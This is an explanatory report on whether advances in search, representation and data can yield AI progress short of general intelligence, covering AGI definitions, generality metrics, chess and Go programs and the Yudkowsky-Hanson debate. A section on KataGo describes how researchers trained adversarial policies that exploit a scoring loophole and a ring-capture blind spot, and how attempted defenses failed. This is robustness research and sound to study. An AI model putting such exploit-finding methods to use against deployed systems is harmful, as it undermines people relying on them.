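# Can gains in handling complexity produce AI advances short of general intelligence?

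## What handling complexity means, and what general intelligence means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do things people do with their minds, such as playing a game, translating a letter or planning a journey. John McCarthy coined the field's name for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. For most of its history, the field's successes have been narrow systems, which researchers built or trained for a single task or a closely related family of tasks. Many of these systems became far better because they could cope with more complexity. Human-level general intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), seems different. It is the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can.

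Researchers disagree about how handling complexity relates to general intelligence. Gains in handling complexity might take a system very far while it remains narrow. The largest advances might instead require general intelligence, with little before it that compares. Or general intelligence might just be what results when enough of these gains accumulate. Choosing among these possibilities requires knowing what the gains are and what "general" means.

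### Three kinds of gain

The complexity of a task is how much a system must take into account to succeed at it: the number of possibilities, the interactions among parts, the variety of situations, the number of steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, picture it as a maze, which gets harder with every step between the entrance and the exit and with every extra choice at a junction. The arithmetic behind the picture is simple and rather brutal. If each junction offers *b* ways on, and the route passes *d* junctions, the number of different routes is

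$$\underbrace{b \times b \times \cdots \times b}_{d} = b^d$$

A maze with three paths onward at each of ten junctions has $3^{10}$ = 59,049 routes. With twenty junctions it has about 3.5 billion, because doubling the depth squares the count. A computer that checks a thousand times as many routes in the same time gets only about six junctions deeper, since $3^6$ is 729, which is close to a thousand.

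A system can still improve by searching more. The search space of a task is the set of all the candidates a system could consider, such as moves, plans, programs or proofs. A family loading a car for a holiday is searching when it tries one arrangement of suitcases after another until the boot closes. With more patience, it can try more arrangements without understanding anything new about luggage. Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* describes problem solving as searching a space of potential solutions for the true one or the best one. It also gives the standard example of the limits of search, which is chess. A program could in theory find the correct value of any position by following every line of play to the end of the game, but for most positions the tree of moves is too large, so programs estimate the value instead.

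Another way is to find a better representation, the internal form in which a system encodes a problem. For example, a visitor crossing a large city faces hundreds of turnings on a street map. On a diagram of the underground railway, she has a choice only where two lines meet, which may happen three times on her journey. The trip is the same, but *b* and *d* are both smaller, and a search that was hopeless on the street map takes a few seconds. The diagram also has a drawback, which is that it leaves out most of the city and so is useless for finding a bakery.

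The remaining kind of gain comes from more data. A pharmacist who has read ten thousand handwritten prescriptions can read a scrawl that a newcomer couldn't, mostly because she has seen something similar before. She may be no quicker than the newcomer at learning anything else.

In real systems, these three gains often occur together, so it is often hard to tell which one produced an improvement. A better representation makes the same amount of search more effective, and modern systems usually get better representations by training on more data.

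### Competing definitions of general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI are based on breadth, meaning how many kinds of task a system can perform as well as a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report an influential version by Morris and colleagues, who consider the range of tasks on which a system reaches a set level of performance and grade that level against skilled adults. "Competent" means reaching the 50th percentile of those adults on most tasks, "expert" the 90th, and "virtuoso" the 99th. A Go program can reach the virtuoso level and still be narrow, because it only plays Go.

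Breadth definitions differ widely in which tasks they cover and which people they use for comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several that forecasters use. One requires an AI to do most economically valuable work. Another requires it to perform most human professions at least as well as a typical human does. A much stricter one requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses no economic criterion and sets the standard at the cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have. It excludes motor skills and does not require the combined expertise of everyone. A forecast of "AGI by 2035" could be correct under one of these definitions and off by decades under another.

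All of these definitions face an objection. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a very large collection of narrow capabilities could nearly satisfy a breadth definition without having whatever the definition was meant to capture. Suppose a company connected ten thousand narrow programs to a switchboard that sent each request to the right one. The system would score well on a long list of tasks, but it couldn't handle a new task that none of its programs covered.

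*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes the term "human-level". It argues that people differ in ability, schooling and the tools they use, that there is no agreed list of tasks, and that humans are not general in any formal sense, since they fail at large sums that any computer can do easily. This is a good argument against treating AGI as a theoretical property about which one could prove things. It is a weaker argument against ordinary comparisons, which can specify which people, which tasks and how much time. People use comparisons such as "as fit as a professional footballer" without a formal definition.

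### Skill, and how a system came by it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence differently in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills, and uses the word intelligence only for the second. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors (what it started with) and its experience into new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from anything it met before. If two people with the same starting point come to speak equally good French, one in six months and the other in ten years, a French exam will not show the difference Chollet wants to measure.

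The reason this matters so much for machines is that developers can buy skill. Chollet describes two currencies. An engineer can put her own knowledge into the program, as when she studies a type of IQ question, works out the trick and writes it down as code; the program then answers correctly, and the intelligence involved was hers. Or she can pay in training data. His example here is almost insultingly simple, a lookup table:

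1. Record a great many situations from a video game, each paired with a good action.
2. When a new situation comes up, find the recorded one most similar to it.
3. Do whatever the table lists for that one.

If the recordings cover the game densely enough, the table plays well. Chollet thinks such a table could "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited training data. But the rule for judging similarity fixes the table's ability to generalize from the start, and more recordings only reduce the number of situations that are new to it.

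His real-life example is OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet thinks people misread results like these because they reason from the human case. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have used a general ability to learn. That inference fails for a program that acquired its skill another way. The program's skill can still be useful, and Chollet grants that task performance is the right measure when the task itself is all one wants. A hospital that wants scans read accurately has little reason to care whether the system reading them could also learn other tasks.

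Chollet's definition has its own problems. He concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. People are good at finding short routes through a few points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats that concession as a contradiction in terms. Testing is a further problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. Definitions based on acquiring skills may be too narrow, because they rely on one class of abstract puzzle (the ARC tests that Chollet built) and so end up measuring aptitude for that puzzle.

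### Measuring how far and how evenly a system succeeds

Both families of definition are hard to quantify. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, try to do so by taking the difficulty of tasks into account. They note that nobody minds when an ordinary calculator fails on numbers too long for its display. It is still a general multiplier, because it fails only when the numbers get too big. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, because it would fail on a whole family of multiplications, including very easy ones.

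An agent characteristic curve plots a system's success rate against task difficulty, and shows which sort of failure the system has. If the system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every task beyond it, the curve drops sharply at that point. If the curve instead stays near 40% at all difficulties, something other than difficulty determines which tasks the system can do.

Capability is about how far to the right the curve reaches. Generality is about how little the results vary among tasks of the same difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo write the generality of an agent *j* as

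$$\gamma_j = \frac{1}{\sum_{h} \left(\sigma_j^{[h]}\right)^2}$$

where $\sigma_j^{[h]}$ is the standard deviation of its results on all tasks of difficulty *h*. If the agent solves every task at a given level, or none of them, that level adds nothing to the sum. They give the example of an agent A that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and an agent B that is perfect up to difficulty 2, where both fail at everything harder. The sum is zero for both, so both have infinite generality, and they are equal in that respect. But A is plainly the more capable. In fact A dominates B, in that A solves every task B solves.

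A third agent, C, extends their example. Suppose there are four kinds of task in equal numbers, with difficulties from 0 to 20, and C solves every task of one kind and none of the other three. C then succeeds a quarter of the time at each level, so the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the generality over twenty levels is about 0.27. C can solve tasks far too difficult for A, but it fails at tasks that are easy for B.

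A fourth agent shows up a flaw in the formula. Let D fail at everything below difficulty 15 and solve everything from 15 to 20. At no level do its results vary, so the formula makes it perfectly general, which is absurd for a system that can do only hard things. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use a different formula that does not have this problem. They define capability as the area under the curve,

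$$\Psi_j = \int_0^\infty \psi_j(h)\,dh$$

where $\psi_j(h)$ is the average success at difficulty *h*. They then measure how far the successes depart from a perfect cliff with that same area. This quantity is the spread, and generality is one divided by it:

$$\Gamma_j = \frac{1}{S_j}, \qquad S_j = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi_j(h)\,dh - \Psi_j^2}$$

For a cliff at difficulty 5 the integral is 12.5, twice that is 25, the capability squared is also 25, and the spread is zero. The four agents come out like this:

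| Agent | What it solves | Capability (2021) | Generality (2018 formula) | Generality (2021 formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everything up to 5 | 5 | infinite | infinite |
| B | everything up to 2 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| C | one kind of task in four, up to 20 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| D | everything from 15 to 20, nothing easier | 5 | infinite | 0.08 |

A and B are equally general but differ in capability, while A and C are equally capable but differ enormously in generality. (C reaches difficulty 20 on only a quarter of the tasks, so measuring capability by area gives it no more credit than A. In everyday speech, "capable" often refers to the highest difficulty a system can reach.) The definitions therefore don't require capability and generality to move together, and whether they do in actual systems is an empirical question.

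Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured capability and generality on several tests. In one, the letter series, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue sequences of letters. Two of the programs worked by spotting regular steps through the alphabet. Like agent C, they scored very well on capability but had lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series of that one type and missed simple series of other types. But on another test, simple programs that learn from reward had about the same capability as the people and were more general.

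The correlation between capability and generality also varied from test to test. It was 0.03, effectively zero, among 496 people solving mazes, and 0.36 among the 48 people doing letter series. It was 0.92 for recognizing objects in distorted images, though the researchers suspect that the experiment's design produced much of that correlation. It was negative for 419 programs sorting iris flowers into species.

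Each of these tests covers one sort of task, so "general" here means performing evenly across letter series, or across mazes, and not across everything people can do. The scores also depend on how difficulty is measured, and for the iris flowers a change of measure changed which program came out as the most general. The choice of formula matters too. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that generality replace "intelligence" as the basis for evaluating language models, reasonably, because two systems with the same average score can have quite different curves. But its formula for spread, though presented as following the 2021 work, measures a different quantity, which is how widely successes scatter around their average difficulty. Under that formula a perfect cliff no longer has zero spread, and agent B would come out as more general than agent A. The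 distinction between capability and generality still looks sound, but any particular generality score deserves some suspicion.

A rougher comparison supports the same conclusion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on the complexity of the goals they can pursue and, separately, on generality. They give Waymo's driverless car a 4 for complexity and a 2 for generality, and they give ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot from OpenAI, a 3 for both. The car therefore ranks above the chatbot on goal complexity and below it on generality, though these grades are two people's judgements rather than measurements.

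### "AI-complete" tasks

Long before anyone proposed such measures, researchers informally called a task "AI-complete" if it needed general intelligence. The term dates from the 1980s and is modeled on "NP-complete", which in computer science describes problems where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for a whole class. Shapiro calls an area AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He includes natural language because understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge. He also includes knowledge representation and reasoning, vision, robotics, learning, and problem solving, so his list covers most of the field.

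In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy tries to define the idea precisely. He imagines an oracle that can answer any question that any human mind could answer. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a reasonably fast procedure can turn every other problem the oracle solves into an instance of it. The Turing test, in which a machine must answer questions as a person would, qualifies almost by definition, because the questions can be about anything. Chess does not qualify, because a starting position on a chessboard holds too little information to encode, for example, a question about medieval history. Yampolskiy lists machine translation as a likely candidate, and argues that writing programs from a description in plain language is at least as hard as any problem in the class.

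Language models now routinely translate and write code. Perhaps translation never needed general intelligence and the label was a mistake. Perhaps the models already have some general intelligence. Or perhaps they still fall short of the standard behind the label, which was to use language as well as a native speaker in every respect. The last reply is reasonable but easy to abuse. Shapiro remarks that defining AI as whatever only people can do is self-defeating, since each task drops out of the definition as soon as a program can do it. His example is symbolic integration in calculus, which was once an AI project and later became a feature of ordinary commercial software.

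### Three views, and what would count as an advance

Answers to the main question fall into roughly three groups. The groups have no settled names, so this report calls them the separable, threshold and continuum views.

On the separable view, AI can make large and useful gains in handling complexity, in one area or several, without becoming more general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* leans toward this view, since it denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful sense and argues for specialized systems.

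On the threshold view, general reasoning is a distinct achievement, and there are few comparable gains before it. Systems without it will keep failing in situations their developers did not prepare them for, and much of the value lies in handling those situations. The best-known argument comes from Chollet, who writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general." A mind with general abilities can learn chess, he argues, but building a chess program does not lead to those abilities.

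On the continuum view, enough gains in handling complexity add up to general intelligence. Systems gain wider coverage and have fewer gaps as they improve, but there is no single point at which they become general. Whether an advance fell "short of" general intelligence is therefore a question of how far along the continuum it was.

Chollet also lends support to this last view, because he insists that general intelligence is a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. He can consistently hold that generality comes in degrees and that accumulating skill does not increase it.

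All three views depend on what counts as a substantial advance, and people who argue about them often mean different things by it. It may be a large gain on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but they are also where bought skill is hardest to tell from any other kind. It may be a scientific result, a new finding that other researchers can check and build on. Such a result is harder to fake, but it may tell us little about how the system will do on the next problem. Or it may be economic use, when people pay for a system or rely on it to get work done. Use is good evidence that a system is worth having but poor evidence of how clever it is, since a mediocre skill that costs almost nothing can attract many buyers.

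## Chess and Go: larger searches and learned judgement

For decades, many people took chess to be a test of general intelligence. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the George Mason University economist recalls that people in the 1960s thought anything that could play chess had to be smart, so whoever solved chess could solve the rest.

Others doubted that computers would get that far. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He complained above all about the combinatorial explosion, the same growth that gives a maze with twenty junctions billions of routes. He argued that methods that worked on small problems ran out of time on realistic ones unless people supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge. Chess programs still played no better than human amateurs. The British government relied on his report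 when it ended support for AI research at most universities.

Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He expected that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. His prediction applies the threshold view to a single skill, since it implies that the highest level of chess requires general intelligence.

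### How a chess program looks ahead

A classic chess program tries each of its own moves, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, down to some fixed depth. There it estimates who is ahead, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. It then works backward from those estimates, assuming that each side picks its best move. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) means examining

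$$35^8 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{12}$$

positions, or 2.3 trillion.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves it a pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. It turns to move B and finds that it would lose its queen to the first reply it examines. It can reject move B without examining the other 34 replies, because the opponent needs only one such reply to make B worse than A. The name comes from two running numbers, alpha and beta, which record the best result that each side can already force.

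The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it always happens to look at the best move first, then at every other level of the tree a single reply settles the matter, and the count falls from $b^d$ to roughly $b^{d/2}$:

$$35^{8/2} = 35^4 \approx 1.5 \text{ million}$$

(The exact minimum is about twice that, which makes no difference here.) Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess machine, examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the full search takes about three hours and the pruned search takes less than a hundredth of a second. If the moves are in random order, the pruned search examines closer to $b^{3d/4}$ positions, or 1.8 billion, which takes nine seconds. Real programs get near the best case by running a quick shallow search first and using its results to sort the moves for the deeper one.

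The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described remains, but each extra half-move now multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35, instead of by 35. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found that searching one more half-move added roughly 200 rating points, though the gain shrank at greater depths. So chess programs improved steadily while the computation they needed grew exponentially, and faster hardware kept supplying it.

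Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. It ran on 480 chips IBM designed for chess. Its evaluation formula weighed about 8,000 features of a position, and the engineers tuned much of it by hand with help from a grandmaster. Deep Blue fits well with François Chollet's account of how developers can give a system skill without making it intelligent, because people supplied most of its chess knowledge.

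Deep Blue could only play chess. Its chips generated chess moves in their circuitry, so even draughts would have required new hardware. Hofstadter had already told the *New York Times* after the first match that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't.

His prediction failed because he reasoned from the human case, the mistake Chollet describes. Hanson argues that the mistake was common because people without long experience in AI see a machine match humans at one task and conclude that it can match them at every task. People who have worked on AI for a long time can look at an impressive program and list the assumptions that made its problem easier. For chess, the list would include rules that never change, a board both players can see completely, and a result that a few lines of code can check.

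### Go: learning what to look at

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player usually has around 250 legal moves. With perfect move ordering, searching eight half-moves ahead means examining $250^4$, or 3.9 billion, positions, which would take about twenty seconds at Deep Blue's speed. Evaluating the resulting positions is the harder problem. In chess, counting the pieces is quick and gives a good indication of who is winning. Go programs needed judgement more than speed because no such simple measure works in Go, where a group of thirty stones may already be lost without any obvious sign on the board.

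DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, supplied the judgement with neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets. The first AlphaGo learned from a large collection of games by strong human players and then improved by playing itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used no human games at all. It began with random play and repeated the following cycle:

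1. The network takes in a position, along with the few positions before it, and produces two things. One is a probability for every legal move, written *P*, which says how promising the move looks at a glance. The other is a value between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win.
2. A tree search uses those estimates to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move of the game. In each simulation it walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, asks the network about that position, and passes the value back up to all the moves that led there.
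3. The program plays a move, favoring the ones that the search visited most often.
4. It plays both sides of the game in this way until someone wins.
5. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the visit counts from the search, and its values move closer to the actual results. The improved network goes back to step 1.

The important choice in step 2 is which branch to follow. At each position *s* the search takes the move *a* with the highest value of

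$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average value that the search has found after that move, *N* is the number of times it has tried the move, the sum runs over all moves *b* at the position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that look promising but have rarely been tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

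For example, take *c* = 1 and a position with 100 visits so far. Move A has had 80 visits, with an average value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 10/81, or about 0.55. Move B has had only 9 visits, with an average value of 0.3 and a probability of 0.3, so it scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.6. The search tries B next, even though A has done better so far. If B's average is still 0.3 after ten more visits, its score falls to about 0.46 and the search returns to A. A move with a probability near zero gets hardly any visits, so the program avoids searching through 250 options at every turn.

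The cycle works because a search is usually better than the glance it started from. When training teaches the network to guess what the search would have concluded, the next search starts from a better glance and reaches further. Measured in weights, the training signal is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. The result of the game is *z* and the network's prediction of it is *v*, while $\pi_a$ is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a* and $p_a$ is the probability that the network gave it. Training lowers $\ell$, which pulls both guesses toward what the search and the game actually produced.

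### What three days of self-play produced

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it played that version in a formal match. *Learning to play Go from scratch* (2017), a commentary in *Nature* by a computer scientist and two members of the American Go Association, reports that it won 100–0 under conditions like those of human games. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a later version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

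DeepMind also tested how good the larger network was without any search, when it simply played its first choice. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the results were:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo as it beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo as it beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
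| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 program, which had used a great deal of search. Adding search raised its strength by over 2,000 rating points. The result depended on both, since the search would have been useless without the learned judgement, and the judgement came from training on searches.

It is harder to say how efficiently the program learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, discussed it in his post *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), where a commenter tried to compare the program with all of humanity. If 120 million serious players over the centuries had each played two games a day for sixty years, or about 44,000 games, they would have played about five trillion games in total, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero needed.

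Other commenters replied that the number of games is a poor measure of human learning. Go players also solve set problems and go over games together, and separate players keep rediscovering the same things. The commenter's own figures also allow a less flattering comparison. One strong professional needs at most tens of thousands of games, and AlphaGo Zero played about a hundred times as many in its three-day run. By Chollet's standard, which counts the experience that a skill costs, the professional is the better learner. (She also inherits what earlier players worked out, which AlphaGo Zero did not, so the comparison isn't clean in this direction either.)

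### What AlphaZero and MuZero removed

DeepMind's next two programs dropped more of what people had been supplying.

| Program | What people still supplied |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, some hand-made Go features, the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules, and the fact that a rotated or reflected Go board is equivalent |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules of each game |
| MuZero (2019) | The legal moves in the actual position, and the result or score |

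AlphaZero used one method for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Chess and shogi lack Go's symmetries, so the programmers removed the shortcut that relied on them. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, after four hours of training. In a first match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the other 72, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

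MuZero looks ahead using three learned functions instead of the game's rules. The first turns what the program observes into an internal representation, the second predicts how a given move will change that representation and what reward will follow, and the third produces move probabilities and a value, much as before. The representation only has to contain whatever helps predict rewards, values and good moves, so it need not resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Because it didn't need the rules to plan, it could also learn 57 Atari video games, on which it set a new record for average performance.

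The method had become much more general, but each trained program remained narrow. DeepMind trained a new network for every game, and the one that played chess couldn't play shogi. Phrases such as "AlphaZero mastered three games" can obscure this distinction, because no single trained network mastered all three.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional card-game player, explained in the comments on Yudkowsky's post why Go suited this approach. The game is bounded and deterministic, nothing is hidden, victory is well defined, and the board shows nearly everything a player needs to know to continue. Earlier moves also matter because the ko rule forbids certain repetitions. Mowshowitz correctly guessed that the same approach would work for chess, but he was less sure about poker. He noted that a program that practices only against itself learns to meet expert play, and he wondered whether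 an opponent could exploit it with strategies it had trained itself never to use.

Another commenter questioned the chess result because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialized AI chips, which by the commenter's estimate gave it about 5,000 times the raw processing power of Stockfish's computer. If each doubling of speed adds 20 rating points, equal power would add about 240 points to Stockfish's rating. It would then score roughly 80% against the version AlphaZero played, compared with AlphaZero's 64%. The commenter suggested that chess programs might therefore still be better off without a neural network.

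In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced most of its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor, and the program became much stronger. It kept its alpha-beta search, a method from the 1950s, which worked very well with the learned evaluation. The skeptic was right that searching through large numbers of positions was still very useful.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

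Mowshowitz's worry also applied to Go, even though nothing in Go is hidden. KataGo is a free program that learns by self-play in the manner of AlphaGo Zero and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to defeat it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's own network during its search to predict the replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

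The first trick they found was almost a technicality. Their adversary left stray stones inside KataGo's territory and then passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and it lost because the strict scoring rules in use did not count territory with stray stones in it. Players objected that no human would score the game like that, so the researchers gave KataGo a defense against the trick and trained the adversary again.

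The second adversary exploits a real weakness in KataGo's play. It builds a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding the group with a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the adversary captures dozens of stones at once. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

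The adversary was otherwise a poor player, and amateurs beat it easily. But Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned its strategy by studying the games, then won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo program online without computer help during play. The adversary also won a few percent of its games against two other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained on, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

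Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun using, added hand-made positions with these rings to the program's training. The second repeatedly trained a defender against an attacker, then a new attacker against that defender. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board differently, in case the old design was at fault. The defended programs resisted the original attack, but new attackers trained against each of them won 91% of games against the program with the added positions, 81% against the one trained in repeated rounds, and 78% against the transformer. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

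The natural explanation is self-play. Both players in a training game share one network, so if that network misjudges rings, neither player will play to exploit the mistake, and the training data will contain few examples of it. More search doesn't help much, because it relies on the same faulty judgement. This limits both of the gains that made AlphaGo Zero so strong.

KataGo's losses also complicate the idea that a program can be narrow but complete in its own area. The agent characteristic curve plots success against difficulty, and one would expect a superhuman Go player to solve every easy problem and fail only on the hardest. KataGo instead fails on a type of position that a decent amateur can read. This hardly matters for analyzing professional games, since professionals don't play that way. But a 97% loss rate to a weak player is a serious defect when someone gains from finding the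 flaw.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky and Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, because he believed intelligence comes mostly from a few deep insights about how to build a mind. Hanson thought intelligence comes mostly from a large stock of accumulated knowledge and specialized parts, which no single project could replace quickly.

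Yudkowsky read AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of knowledge a newcomer was supposed to need. DeepMind had also not needed a market of suppliers for specialized components, since the new design was simpler than the old one. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being so strong that humans could no longer compete, without any program improving its own design. He did not claim that the program was a general AI, and he said that humans do things it does not.

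He also anticipated the reply that the real world contains many facts nobody can derive through self-play. One commenter gave the example of a person who has never been to China, or heard or read anything about it, and who cannot work out facts about the country by thinking hard. In Go, by contrast, the rules contain everything needed.

Hanson himself replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line through data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an admirable addition, but only one more such tool. Software that does a broad job combines many tools, he argued, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the combination, so we can learn little from one tool's success at one task about how complicated a broad system must be.

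Behind this stands Hanson's view of intelligence, which he summarizes for AI Impacts as having many not-fully-general tools. A commenter sympathetic to him compared it to a toolbox. A toolbox doesn't contain a wardrobe-builder and a separate chest-of-drawers-builder. It contains a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, each good for one narrow step, and it is general because together they cover most jobs. Hanson also grants that AlphaGo was a "lump", a bigger jump than steady progress would give, but he thinks that computing has produced lumps of about that size for seventy years. (He draws conclusions from this about how far off human-level AI is.)

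His reply seems right about what AlphaGo Zero could do, but a bit too quick about what it replaced. Earlier chess and Go programs were complicated combinations of hand-made parts, and one commenter objected that a simple tool had replaced the whole combination. That makes it more than another item in the toolbox, and raises the question of how many other combinations a simple tool could replace.

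Yudkowsky's main example was the difference between humans and chimpanzees rather than Go. He attributed that difference to a better brain design, while Hanson attributed it to a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, sided with Hanson, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of a set of intelligence-like tests, and are clearly ahead only in learning from others. McCluskey asked why, if humans had a much better general reasoner, it would be so hard to see at the age of three. One could answer that human brains mature slowly, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

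### The complexity test, and what followed

When someone in the discussion asked Hanson's supporters what would change their minds, one proposed a good test: long-run data showing that AI systems become more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson is right if each new success requires more subsystems and more special-case handling, as in ordinary software, while Yudkowsky is right if new insights keep removing the need for parts that people used to build by hand.

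The progression from AlphaGo to MuZero supports Yudkowsky's view. Each step removed something that people had supplied, and the programs became stronger or could play more games. MuZero added a learned model of what happens next, but this one component replaced a separate rulebook for every game.

Results in other games support Hanson more. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, ranked above 99.8% of active players. It started from nearly a million recorded human games and needed a league of opponents, some of which trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores both men's predictions, uses StarCraft II and Dota 2 as evidence that more realistic games require human data. This is right about StarCraft II, but OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, started from random play rather than human games. Its engineers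 did design its rewards and script some of its choices by hand.

KataGo still focused on Go, but it was more complicated than AlphaGo Zero. Its creator, David Wu, added features that AlphaGo Zero had done without, such as information about which stones are close to capture. He also had the network predict who would own each point of the board. With these and several more general improvements, he reported reaching the level of a leading earlier program with about a fiftieth of the computation. After the ring attack, hand-made positions were added to KataGo's training. People thus put detail back in, sometimes to save computation and sometimes because the simple method had left a weakness.

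The retrospective also finds that Hanson did better on hardware. He had written that AI succeeds when falling costs let people apply old methods more vigorously, while Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more and thought that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer. AlphaGo Zero partly supports both views. Its design was new, and it needed only four specialized chips to play a match. But training took far more computing power than playing, and finishing it in three days required a large amount of hardware. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate the practice games.

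One weakness of the test is that its result depends on where one looks for the complexity. A participant suggested the size of the compiled program as a rough measure, but noted that learned complexity must count for something, or else one could call an empty interpreter the program and everything fed into it data. AlphaGo Zero's network consists mainly of repeated blocks with about 1.2 million weights each. The version trained for three days had 19 of these blocks, or about 22 million weights, and the version trained for 40 days had 39, or about 46 million. The instructions for building the larger network are hardly longer, but the trained network is twice as big, and nobody can read it as one reads Deep Blue's evaluation formula.

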